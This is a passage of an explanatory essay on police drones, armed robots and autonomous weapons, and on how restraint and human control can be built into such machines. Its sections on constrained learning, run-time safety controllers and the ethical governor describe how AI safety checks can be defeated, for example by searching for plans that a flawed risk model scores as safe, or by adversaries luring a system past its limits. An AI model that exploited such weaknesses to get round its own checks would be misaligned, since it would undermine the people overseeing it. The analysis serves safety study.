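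A car can sometimes outrun a police drone, despite the title of Police1's *‘You’re not going to outrun a drone’* (2026), which describes a Florida department with 14 drones. The Skydio X10, the model Miami Beach flies, has a top speed of about 45 miles an hour, and 45% of the chases in Reaves's database exceeded 70 miles an hour. A drone can cut corners that a car can't, but it will fall behind a faster car on a long straight road.

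Police could also let drivers go, but that gives drivers a reason to flee. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court sided with a deputy who had ended a chase by ramming a speeding car, paralysing its driver. The driver argued that the police could have stopped chasing him. The Court answered that requiring police to do so would teach suspects that they could escape by driving recklessly enough. This objection is serious, but it is much weaker when police can keep the driver in sight from the air or arrest him later.

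### Do suspects slow down?

In a study that Alpert describes, researchers interviewed 146 jailed people who had fled from police by car. More than 70% said they would have slowed down once they felt safe, which meant being about 2.2 blocks ahead of the police on town streets and about 2.5 miles ahead on freeways. But 53% were willing to run "at all costs" while the police were behind them. These findings are compatible because a driver who will not stop for a patrol car may still slow down when it disappears.

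These answers are a weak guide to what drivers do. The interviews are about thirty years old and cover only people the police had caught, some of whom may have wanted to sound responsible. The IOPC also describes two counterexamples from 2025/26, in which people died after officers had decided not to pursue. One was a motorcyclist who sped away from a police car answering another call. The other was a driver whom officers suspected of being under the influence. The officers had switched off their lights and slowed down, and about 15 minutes later the car was found in a ditch.

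Changes in police rules offer better evidence about the whole trade-off. When the Miami-area force limited chases to violent felonies in 1992, the number of chases fell by 82% the next year. In Omaha, a more permissive rule in 1993 increased chases by more than 600%. Agencies can therefore decline most chases.

New York has since expanded police chases and then restricted them. The crime analyst Jeff Asher, in *New Research Highlights the Cost of Police Pursuits*, summarises a 2026 study by John Hall and Justin Nix. Chases rose from about 8 a month to more than 160 between 2022 and early 2025, and collisions rose in proportion. When the police department tightened its rules in February 2025, chases fell by about three quarters and collisions dropped sharply. Hall and Nix found no credible evidence that the extra chases had reduced shootings or robberies, and no rise in crime after the restriction.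 Because collisions both rose and fell with chases, it is hard to attribute the changes in collisions to anything else. However, New York's traffic is unusual, and the chases may have brought some offenders to court who would otherwise have escaped.

PERF (2023), a US research organisation for police leaders, advises forces to chase only when they suspect a violent crime has been committed and the suspect poses an imminent threat of committing another. Most of the chases in Reaves's database would not meet both conditions.

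### Declining the contest in Palm Springs

On 26 June 2026 a 15-year-old on an electric motorcycle did wheelies in traffic and spun in circles at a junction in Palm Springs, California. Fry (2026) reports in *Teen tries to bait Calif. officers into pursuit* that police thought he was trying "to bait officers into a pursuit". They kept their cars out of sight and followed him by drone into neighbouring Cathedral City. When he stopped at a park, officers moved in and arrested him after a brief scuffle.

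Lieutenant William Hutchinson said the police did not pursue the rider "because we didn't want to endanger other motorists" (quoted in DroneXL, 2026). If the police read him correctly, he wanted to be chased, so pursuing him would have rewarded him. They gave up the contest on the road but still held him to account, which was their purpose. People made the decision not to chase. A drone whose software only kept the rider in view would have followed him equally well if three patrol cars had also been chasing him.

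The case is less convincing as evidence that drones make roads safer. Hutchinson also said that the drone followed the boy "as he drove recklessly throughout the city", so the boy evidently kept driving dangerously even though no car was chasing him. Other road users faced one dangerous vehicle instead of several. The account comes from the police, who have more reason to publicise a drone pursuit that ends well than one that ends in a crash.

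Meberg (2026) reports in *Police share drone footage of stolen vehicle arrest in Cathedral City* that the two cities' forces did something similar five days later, following a stolen vehicle by drone and so avoiding a chase.

### What the trials have measured

Good evidence on police drones is only beginning to appear, and it concerns speed more than safety. University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes the first randomised trial, which the criminologist Scott Mourtgos ran with police in Montgomery County, Maryland. Over five months and 652 flights, drones reached the scene a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrols. In 19.5% of flights, the pilot decided no officer needed to come. Response times also improved on calls without a drone, which suggests the drones freed officers for other work.

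The trial did not test whether drones prevent chases. At its response times, drones would probably often arrive too late, because 57% of the chases in Reaves's database lasted three minutes or less. Palm Springs says its drones launch in about ten seconds and reach most scenes in under a minute, which would be soon enough for many chases. Coverage and launch speed could therefore determine whether a drone can replace a chase.

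San Francisco police planned a trial in which pilots toss a coin to decide whether to send a drone to a lower-priority call. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) lists the outcomes as waiting time, time to clear the call, how the call ends and officers' safety. None of these directly measures whether a drone follows the wrong person.

According to DroneDJ (2025), a study by the drone maker Skydio shows that drones let officers abandon risky ground chases. That is plausible, but the company's examples can't show how many of those chases would have ended safely anyway. The evidence is a little better for GPS tags, which police attach to a fleeing car so that they can drop back and find it later. Hendrix and colleagues cite field trials in which police caught 80% of suspects with no injuries or property damage. The researchers also recommend considering drones, although their own crash data do not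 test them.

### How following can go wrong

Tracking software typically compares successive video frames to find the object whose appearance and movement best match the target. If a man in a dark jacket walks under a bridge and two men in dark jackets come out, the software has to choose one or report that it has lost him. Suppose it scores 1 for following the right person and 0 for anything else. It will always choose someone, because a wrong guess scores the same as reporting a loss. If following the wrong person scores −3 instead, the software should continue only when the probability that it has the right man is above 75%.

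An officer who sees the video later may not realise that the switch happened. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, a machine's error led police to hold a woman and four girls at gunpoint. A number-plate reader had matched the family's car to a stolen motorcycle with the same number from another state. The officers could have caught the error by noticing that the vehicle was not a motorcycle.

Cheap pursuit can multiply such errors by leading police to follow more people. Suppose a department used to make 100 car chases a year and now follows 2,000 people by drone, and that it follows the wrong person in one flight out of 50. It will follow 40 people by mistake each year, compared with two if it had only replaced the 100 chases with drone flights. Each drone flight is much safer than a car chase, so the department may still do less harm overall, but the people it follows by mistake get little of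 the benefit.

Police have already used drones for minor matters. In 2023 New York police announced that they would send drones to check on complaints about large back-garden parties over a holiday weekend. In Desert Hot Springs, a drone helped police catch a boy riding an unlicensed minibike (NBC Palm Springs, 2025). Following him was probably better than ignoring him or chasing him by car, but a department that can follow everyone no longer has to decide which offences justify a pursuit.

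The rider had refused to stop for officers, so he knew they wanted him. Electrek quotes a police statement that he "blew through stop signs" while the drone followed, but the statement does not establish whether he had seen it. A suspect who sees a drone may try to lose it by driving into a tunnel or running into a crowded shop, which would endanger the people inside.

Most drone flights also film people nobody suspects. In Chula Vista, California, which began the first such programme in 2018, drones have taken part in more than 20,000 calls and assisted in 3,038 arrests, according to Government Technology. Each of the other flights could film gardens and streets on the way, though many were no doubt useful, for example in finding missing people. Fairfax County expects about 9,500 drone missions a year, or 26 a day.

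Fairfax County plans to choose its launch sites according to where calls come from, so neighbourhoods that call the police often, or that other people call the police about, will see more drones. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), an independent review of a proposed programme in Berkeley, California, treats racial equity and freedom of speech as central concerns. Montgomery County has promised not to use its drones for patrols or passive surveillance, and it does not equip them with facial recognition. It also publishes their flight paths so residents can see where drones went, but someone a drone followed by mistake may still never find out why.

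### When the machine can use force

The best-known police killing by robot involved no autonomy. In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police steered a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge close to him and detonated the charge. This was apparently the first time US police had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

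Police said that any other approach would have exposed officers to great danger. But if nobody else is in immediate danger, police who risk only a robot can wait, much as an army that risks only a cheap drone can accept a doubtful surrender. In Dallas, Johnson's claim to have planted bombs made waiting look riskier than it would with an isolated suspect.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and no other use of force would work. The department had no armed robots but wanted to be able to equip them with explosives. A week later, after protests, the supervisors reversed the decision and sent the question back to a committee.

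Weapons designed not to kill raise a different problem, because police may use them more readily. In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, which makes the Taser electric-shock weapon, voted 8–4 against the company's proposal for a small police trial of Taser drones. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools. It paused the project within days, but nine of the board's twelve members resigned. They objected that Axon had bypassed them and that the plan would require constant surveillance of the schools.

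The idea has returned in other forms. In September 2024 police in Lubbock, Texas, used a remotely driven robot to release tear gas into a motel room, then to pin down an armed man as he came out. In 2025 Florida funded a school trial of drones that could release pepper spray and that remote pilots would fly at an attacker. People steer these machines and decide when to use force. But if the machines become common, vendors will have the same reason to offer fewer pilots per drone as they have to offer fewer people per camera, and a school attack leaves little time to consult anyone.

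### Rules and gaps

Several levels of American government limit police machines, but each limit covers only part of the problem. The European Union's AI Act is broader, but it focuses on identification.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota law (2015) | Lethal weapons on police drones | Tasers, pepper spray and other weapons meant not to kill |
| Maine law (2015) | Police use of any weaponised drone | Armed robots on the ground |
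| US federal aviation law (2018) | Flying a drone with a dangerous weapon without federal permission | Ground robots; whether a Taser counts is unclear |
| California law on military equipment (2021) | Police use of drones and robots without rules that local elected officials have approved | What those rules allow, including lethal force |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Live biometric identification in public places by police, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats | Following someone without identifying them |

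The three laws on armed drones would not cover the robot in Dallas, because it drove to its target. California's law required San Francisco to vote and made the question public, but it would have allowed the city's first decision to stand.

The EU AI Act's ban on police use of live facial recognition in public has applied since February 2025, but police can still use it to find a suspect in certain serious crimes if national law permits it and a court or independent authority approves. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The ban does not apply to a drone that follows a red jacket across a square without comparing its wearer with a database, because the drone does not identify anyone. European data-protection law still applies, although it was not written for pursuit.

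In the United States, the constitutional limits depend partly on how long the police watch. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that officers in an aeroplane needed no warrant to look into a back garden from public airspace. In 2021 a federal appeals court found Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme unconstitutional because it recorded movements across the city for many hours a day and let police reconstruct where people had been. A ten-minute drone flight after an emergency call is closer to the 1986 case, but stored recordings from thousands of flights could come to resemble the Baltimore programme, especially if software can search them for the same person.

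Local rules are easier to adapt to new machines, but also easier to relax. In March 2024 San Francisco voters approved a measure that lets police use drones alongside car chases or instead of them. It also allowed officers to chase suspects by car for more types of offence.

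## Can restraint be built into the machine?

Laws and police rules restrain a machine only through the people who use it. Engineers can also try to make the machine itself avoid harm. They can subtract a penalty for harm from its reward, limit the average harm its policy may cause, or add a separate check that blocks individual actions. These designs can lead to different behaviour even when everyone agrees on how much harm is acceptable.

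### A penalty, a limit and a check

Suppose a machine can attack a vehicle in two ways. Option A succeeds 90% of the time and injures an average of 0.20 bystanders per attack. Option B succeeds 80% of the time and injures an average of 0.05. The people who deploy the machine will accept an average of at most 0.10 injured bystanders per attack.

If the designer uses a penalty, the machine scores 1 for a win and loses a weight, w, for each injury. Option A is then worth 0.90 − 0.20w and option B is worth 0.80 − 0.05w, so the machine picks B only if w is above 0.10 / 0.15, or two thirds. If w is 0.6, it picks A every time and causes twice the acceptable harm. The necessary weight also depends on the enemy. If the enemy learns to counter option B and cuts its success to 70%, w has to exceed four thirds.

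Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the limit instead of guessing the weight. In the standard form, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out, training looks for the policy π that achieves

max V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where V(π) is the expected total reward, C(π) is the expected total harm and d is the limit. Many algorithms do this with a penalty that adjusts itself. After each round of training, the weight rises if the harm was above d and falls if it was below.

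A limit on average harm still allows option A. If the machine picks A a fraction x of the time, its average harm is 0.20x + 0.05(1 − x), which reaches 0.10 when x is one third. The best policy under the limit therefore picks A at random with probability one third.

The self-adjusting penalty may not settle on that mixture. When the weight is below two thirds, the machine picks A and exceeds the limit by 0.10, which raises the weight. When the weight is above two thirds, the machine picks B and stays 0.05 under the limit, so the weight falls half as fast as it rose. *CSPO* (2026) describes this kind of overshooting as a weakness of the standard method and proposes a correction. An engineer who stops training while the weight is below two thirds could end up with a machine that always picks A.

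A check on each action rejects anything with an expected harm above 0.10, so only option B remains.

| Design | What the machine picks | Wins | Injuries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight below two thirds | A every time | 90% | 0.20 |
| Penalty, weight above two thirds | B every time | 80% | 0.05 |
| Limit of 0.10 on the average | A one time in three | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Check on each action, set at 0.10 | B every time | 80% | 0.05 |

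The check follows the law most closely, because proportionality applies to each attack. A force cannot excuse one excessive attack by pointing to two careful ones. In this example, the check lowers the success rate by 3.3 percentage points compared with the average limit. It still does not limit total harm, since a thousand attacks with option B would injure about 50 people.

### What the limits cost in simulated air strikes

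*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a detailed wargame simulator. The programs proposed complete plans for air strikes and could always recommend standing down. Crewed aircraft had to survive, keep a reserve of fuel and stay out of closed airspace, and the researchers accepted violations in at most 5% of missions. They trained each program on 8,000 missions across five scenarios, then tested it on 200 new versions of each scenario.

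The program without constraints earned the highest reward but broke a limit in 44% of its test missions. One program with a limit on its average violation rate could meet that limit overall while breaking the rules at almost four times the allowed rate in a single scenario. The researchers' method allows only plans that a separate risk model predicts to be safe enough. It was the only one whose estimated violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario, and it earned about as much reward as the best of the other constrained programs. But with only 200 missions, a program could break the rules in no more than four of them for its makers to be 95% confident that its true rate was below 5%.

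Limiting violations in each situation, rather than on average, can reduce reward much more when one situation is harder than another. In an example from Bagci and colleagues, a planner meets an easy and a hard situation equally often. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 in both, but violates a constraint 10% of the time in the hard situation and never in the easy one. Standing down earns 0.3 with no violations. A 5% limit on the average violation rate allows the cautious plan in both situations, although all the violations occur in the hard one. A 5% limit in each situation forces the planner to stand down in the hard one, which lowers its average reward from 0.80 to 0.55.

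A learning program also has to discover which plans are safe. To show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5% of the time, it needs at least 59 trials without a violation. For a maximum rate of one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. A program that avoids everything risky may never collect that evidence. It will always stand down, and nobody can tell from its perfect safety record whether a good plan existed. Bagci and colleagues found that none of the methods reliably solved this problem.

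Searching for the best plan can also defeat a check that is usually right. Suppose a machine must reject any plan expected to injure more than 0.10 people. It considers 100 plans that would each injure 0.20 people on average, and the risk model wrongly scores five of them below the limit. The check blocks the other 95, so the machine picks one of the five. Every attack that goes ahead therefore breaks the limit, even though the risk model was right about 95% of the plans. This problem is likely to be worse for limits on civilian harm than for limits on fuel use, because engineers can predict an aircraft's fuel use much more accurately than who is inside a building.

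### The system that pulls up an F-16

Run-time assurance adds a separate, simpler controller that overrides the primary one when it is about to break a safety limit. The main advantage, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, is that the primary controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else, because the guarantee depends only on the simpler one. Engineers can therefore change the primary controller without verifying the whole system again.

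The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict a crash. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, though the pilot can override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio when the system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

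Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. The system contains no machine learning. Its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which put its main job last. It intervenes only after a pilot would have acted, because pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. This ranking limits disruption to the mission but delays the rescue until the last moment. Air Combat Command reports that by 2010 the system had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in tests without a failure.

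This approach is unusually well suited to preventing ground collisions because the ground stays where the map shows it and pulling up is nearly always the right response. It is less suited to protecting civilians, because they may appear anywhere and an enemy may imitate them.

The override also has to come while the system can still avoid causing harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. Suppose a drone dives at 40 metres a second and needs three seconds to turn away. If someone steps into view when the drone is less than 120 metres from the target, no check can save that person. Even if the drone turns away in time, it still carries a warhead and needs somewhere safe to take it.

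### Human training rules on the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme applied similar ideas to AI agents that fly fighter aircraft. Its test aircraft, the X-62A, is an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and accept commands from AI agents. The agents first flew it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023 they flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, while safety pilots sat in the X-62A ready to take over.

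The winner of AlphaDogfight flew within 100 feet of its simulated opponents, which no test range would allow. Pilots' training rules already included numbers, so engineers could turn them into limits that software can monitor. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, twice the usual distance in mock combat, in *Autonomy for the World*. Breaking either limit was a reason to stop the fight. Johns Hopkins APL built the training rules and safety protocols into the software that connected every agent to the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations also lacked limits on how hard an agent could turn without overstressing the airframe, and that the team added these before the dogfights.

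Some of the restraint came from training. Test pilots found Shield AI's agent too aggressive as it closed in for a gun attack, and suggested a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers trained the agent with this rule, and the company reports that both its precision and its safety improved. The restraint does not seem to have made the agent less effective, perhaps because an aircraft that approaches steadily can also aim better.

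DARPA reported no violations of the training rules, which, according to Flying Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, codify airmen's safety and ethical norms. The safety pilots never had to take over, although the aircraft flew nose to nose within about 2,000 feet of each other. Edwards Air Force Base says the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Aerospace America reports that engineers often made changes overnight and loaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. That pace would be reckless without a separate safeguard for the aircraft. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the test pilot school, said in *The AI Test Force* that the system's boundaries let his team fly immature software without really putting the aircraft or crew at risk.

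Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the record of wins and losses for national security reasons. That record could have helped to show how much the rules reduced the agents' performance. In simulations without structural limits, the agents consistently beat human pilots, but nobody outside the programme can tell how much of that advantage remained under the rules. Shield AI says its agents had to win more than 90% of the fights in which they attacked and die in fewer than 10% of those in which they defended, but it does not give their results.

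The published accounts also omit how often the safety software intervened, so it is unclear how much of the clean record is due to the agents having learned the rules and how much to the software correcting them. The number of dogfight flights is unclear too, because Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights began.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

A later test on the same aircraft tried to defeat the safety controller. In September 2024 Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, had a human pilot fly the X-62A and deliberately try to break its limits. Their system, Guardrails, avoids a sudden takeover by mixing the pilot's command with a prepared safety manoeuvre:

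command = (1 − s) × pilot's command + s × safety manoeuvre

The safety manoeuvre's share of control is s = e^(−βh), where h is the margin that would remain if the aircraft began the manoeuvre at once. The designer chooses β. If β is set so that the manoeuvre gets half the control at a margin of 100 feet, it gets a quarter at 200 feet and about 0.1% at 1,000, so a pilot far from any limit hardly notices the system.

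Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and dive out of that band. The aircraft briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because commands take time to affect an aircraft. Designers can allow for this delay by setting the limit a little below the true danger point, but this sacrifices some performance. The model behind the guarantee also ignores wind. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model.

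*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A had no real-world sensors and had not faced contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. Engineers have since filled part of this gap. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that in April 2026 an agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, and that a parallel programme tested improved safety rules that enforce user-set limits. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and programme manager at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone can trust combat AI in real warfare.

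The limits in these flight tests protect the aircraft and the people flying nearby. The tests show that a fast, aggressive program can stay within limits on things it can measure, but it is much harder to determine whether a person on the ground is a soldier.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a check based on the law of war in the late 2000s. His "ethical governor" sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It works in four steps:

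1. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the proposed attack with a list of forbidden ones, such as an attack on a hospital. A single match blocks it.
2. **Orders.** The attack must also fall under a positive instruction, such as an order to destroy that type of target.
3. **Least harm.** The governor searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the job with the least expected harm to civilians.
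4. **Ceiling.** It compares that harm with a maximum that depends on the target's military importance. If every option exceeds the maximum, the robot holds its fire.

In one of Arkin's simulations, the governor blocked an attack on fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. Arkin argued that robots with such a governor could eventually behave better than soldiers, partly because a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself.

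The governor's rules depend on facts that other software supplies. If an image recogniser labels a family as fighters, no prohibition matches and the attack can go ahead. Arkin's simulations supplied those facts, so they tested the governor's reasoning without solving the recognition problem.

### Weapons that can only refuse

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, proposed a more modest design in 2018. A person still chooses the target and orders the strike, so the weapon's software does not have to determine who counts as an enemy. The software detects only people and objects that the law protects, such as a person surrendering or a building marked with a red cross, and blocks strikes on them.

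The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems like this, which look for passing civilians and protective symbols and can pause an attack. It gives no error rates, though the usefulness of such a system depends on them. Suppose commanders order 1,000 strikes, of which 20 would hit something protected, and the software recognises 80% of protected targets but wrongly refuses 5% of lawful ones. It would prevent 16 unlawful strikes and block 49 lawful ones. A commander might accept that trade-off for a weapon that can be sent again, but not for an interceptor with one chance to stop a missile.

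The benefit also depends on commanders staying careful. If they order 100 bad strikes instead of 20 because they trust the software to catch their mistakes, and it blocks 80 of them, then 20 are still carried out and no lives are saved.

An automatic check can be as simple as comparing a target's location with a list of coordinates. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The hospital was on the US military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without the list, and a communications failure prevented them from receiving it in flight. An automatic check could have blocked the attack, but only if someone had loaded the list first.

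Opponents can exploit refusals by hiding behind protected signs. If the weapon only refuses, this tactic does limited damage, because a person can look again and choose another way to attack.

### Can a rule capture proportionality?

The strongest objection to the ethical governor concerns its fourth step. To set a maximum for each target, someone has to decide how many civilian injuries a given military advantage justifies, and the law gives no formula for this. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander were unlikely to weigh the two the same way. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Castro, 2026) adds that using AI for such value judgements could create a gap between legal and moral responsibility.

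Arkin's design is a partial reply, since people set the maximum and the machine only compares numbers. But the maximum can go out of date. Stopping a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town may justify some risk to bystanders. Ten minutes later the launcher may have fired all its rockets, while the drone still applies the old maximum. Designers could make the maximum fall to zero after a few minutes unless a person renews it. The drone would then be unable to attack some lawful targets when jamming cut it off from that person.

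Armies already use numbers in these decisions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US commanders reportedly needed approval from Washington for strikes they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. The threshold determined who had to judge a strike, and officers still had to judge those below it. A machine could similarly use a threshold to refer decisions to a person.

A more convincing reply is that a machine can comply with the rule without calculating the limit exactly, if it stops well short of it. A drone that holds fire whenever it detects a civilian nearby will forgo many lawful attacks, but it doesn't have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. This works best for attacks that can wait. In air defence, holding fire can also kill civilians, because an interceptor that won't fire over a city may let a warhead through.

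### Limits on place, time and type of target

Engineers can avoid many hard judgements by restricting where a weapon operates, for how long, and what it may attack. Suppose a real target appears in each square kilometre every two hours on average, and a civilian vehicle that matches the target profile appears every five hours. A drone that searches ten square kilometres for an hour will meet an average of five targets and two civilian vehicles. If it searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, it will meet an average of about 0.08 targets and 0.03 civilian vehicles.

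The smaller search cuts both the danger and the number of targets by a factor of 60. Limits on area and time improve the ratio of targets to danger only when commanders choose places and times with few civilians. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a specific place and type of target, but neither helped because the place was a petrol station with people at it.

Limiting the type of target can change the ratio directly. If the drone attacks only tanks, it will seldom mistake a civilian vehicle for a target, but if only one target in five is a tank, it will also pass up four fifths of the targets it meets. Such a limit is more attractive for radars and missiles, which civilians don't own, than for lorries, which civilians and both sides use.

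A fence on a map also works only if the machine can determine its position. Suppose a drone may operate inside a square one kilometre across, but jamming can throw off its position estimate by up to 200 metres. The drone is certain to stay inside only if it keeps its estimated position at least 200 metres from every edge. That leaves a square 600 metres across, or 36% of the area. A commander under pressure may be tempted to enlarge the fence rather than accept the smaller area.

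### Testing restraint against opponents

A machine that abstains when unsure needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. The Go program KataGo's estimates of its own chances were unreliable, so high confidence can be least trustworthy against an opponent who has found a weakness. Raising the confidence a weapon needs before it attacks would do little to prevent such errors.

Developers need to test restraint separately from skill. The AlphaDogfight agent that Pope and colleagues trained faced varied opponents, but all of them were trying to win. An opponent that earns points when the machine breaks its limits would search for different weaknesses. It might lure an interceptor over a town or fly close enough to a medical aircraft to confuse a target recogniser, even if that lost it the fight. Singletary and colleagues did something similar when they told their pilot to try to break the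 limits, although the pilot could use only the aircraft's own controls.

Preparing a machine for more opponents can make it worse against ordinary ones, as happened with the simulated runner. Kushwaha and colleagues describe safe learning among several agents, including competing ones, as a young field with many open problems, so there is little evidence yet on how much performance a real weapon would lose.

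A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If Guardrails' 14 test points were independent, a system that failed 19% of such tests would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing them all. For Auto GCAS's 1,670 pull-ups, a failure rate of 0.18% would give the same chance. Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which nobody can demonstrate just by flying. In 2024 Valpiani told reporters that there was no route to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

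Updates make the problem worse, because tests of one version are weaker evidence about the next, and a weapon that has to keep up with a changing enemy will need frequent updates. Engineers therefore have a reason to put the restraint in a small, separate component that they can test thoroughly and then leave alone. Limits on altitude and location suit such a component, but recognising a wounded soldier does not, because the recognition software will itself need retraining as conditions and enemy tactics change.

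## Does human control survive the speed of a contest?

People still have to set the limits on harm that a machine enforces, and many of the hardest judgements remain theirs. Human control means that a person can decide on, limit or stop a use of force, with enough information and in time. An opponent who jams, hides or attacks quickly can deprive that person of information and time.

### Approval, supervision and advance limits

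A person can approve each attack, supervise a machine that attacks unless someone stops it, or set limits before launch and leave the rest to the machine. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, calls approval "in-the-loop" control and supervision "on-the-loop" control. The Patriot air-defence system, which Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), allows both. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator who fails to act because of confusion or distraction therefore prevents an attack in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode.

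| Form of control | What the person must know | How much time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | What the target is, who is near it and why the software proposed it | Long enough to check each proposal, before the chance to attack passes |
| Supervising with power to stop | What each machine is about to attack, and what would make that attack wrong | Long enough to notice an error, understand it and send an order that still takes effect |
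| Setting limits before launch | What the machine could meet during the whole flight, and how it would respond | As long as planning allows before launch, but none afterwards |

Approval becomes difficult when proposals arrive quickly. If software proposes 100 targets an hour, one reviewer has 36 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, the reviewer checks 30 in the first hour and leaves 70 waiting. If it takes ten minutes, the army needs 17 reviewers to keep up. A single reviewer could instead spend ten seconds on each of 90 easy cases and four and a half minutes on each of the ten hard ones, but only if someone can tell which cases are hard before checking them.

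A supervisor has less to do most of the time but may have to act much faster. Suppose a drone's final dive lasts ten seconds, and the supervisor needs four seconds to notice a mistake, four to understand it and one to send the order to stop. That leaves one second. If two drones dive together and the supervisor deals with them in turn, the second order arrives too late.

The supervisor must also be paying attention when the dive begins. Hawley says people are very poor at staying vigilant while nothing unusual happens. After Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft, Major General Michael Vane, then the head of US Army air defence, wrote that the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

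### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

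The crew's main check was a system called identification friend or foe, which sends a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew received no answer, just as they would have from a missile. They could not try a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the airspace.

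The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to answer. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to include an aircraft coming in to land. The inquiry said the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

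*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is compatible with the findings of the British inquiry, which considered the rules themselves inadequate.

The crew's decision also made sense if the display was reliable. Suppose a real missile would kill six people at the battery, and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. Firing then kills fewer people on average whenever the chance of a real missile is above one in four. A crew that trusts its display will put the chance far higher. To doubt the display, the crew needed to know how many friendly aircraft were flying nearby and how often the software mistook one for a missile.

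### The F/A-18

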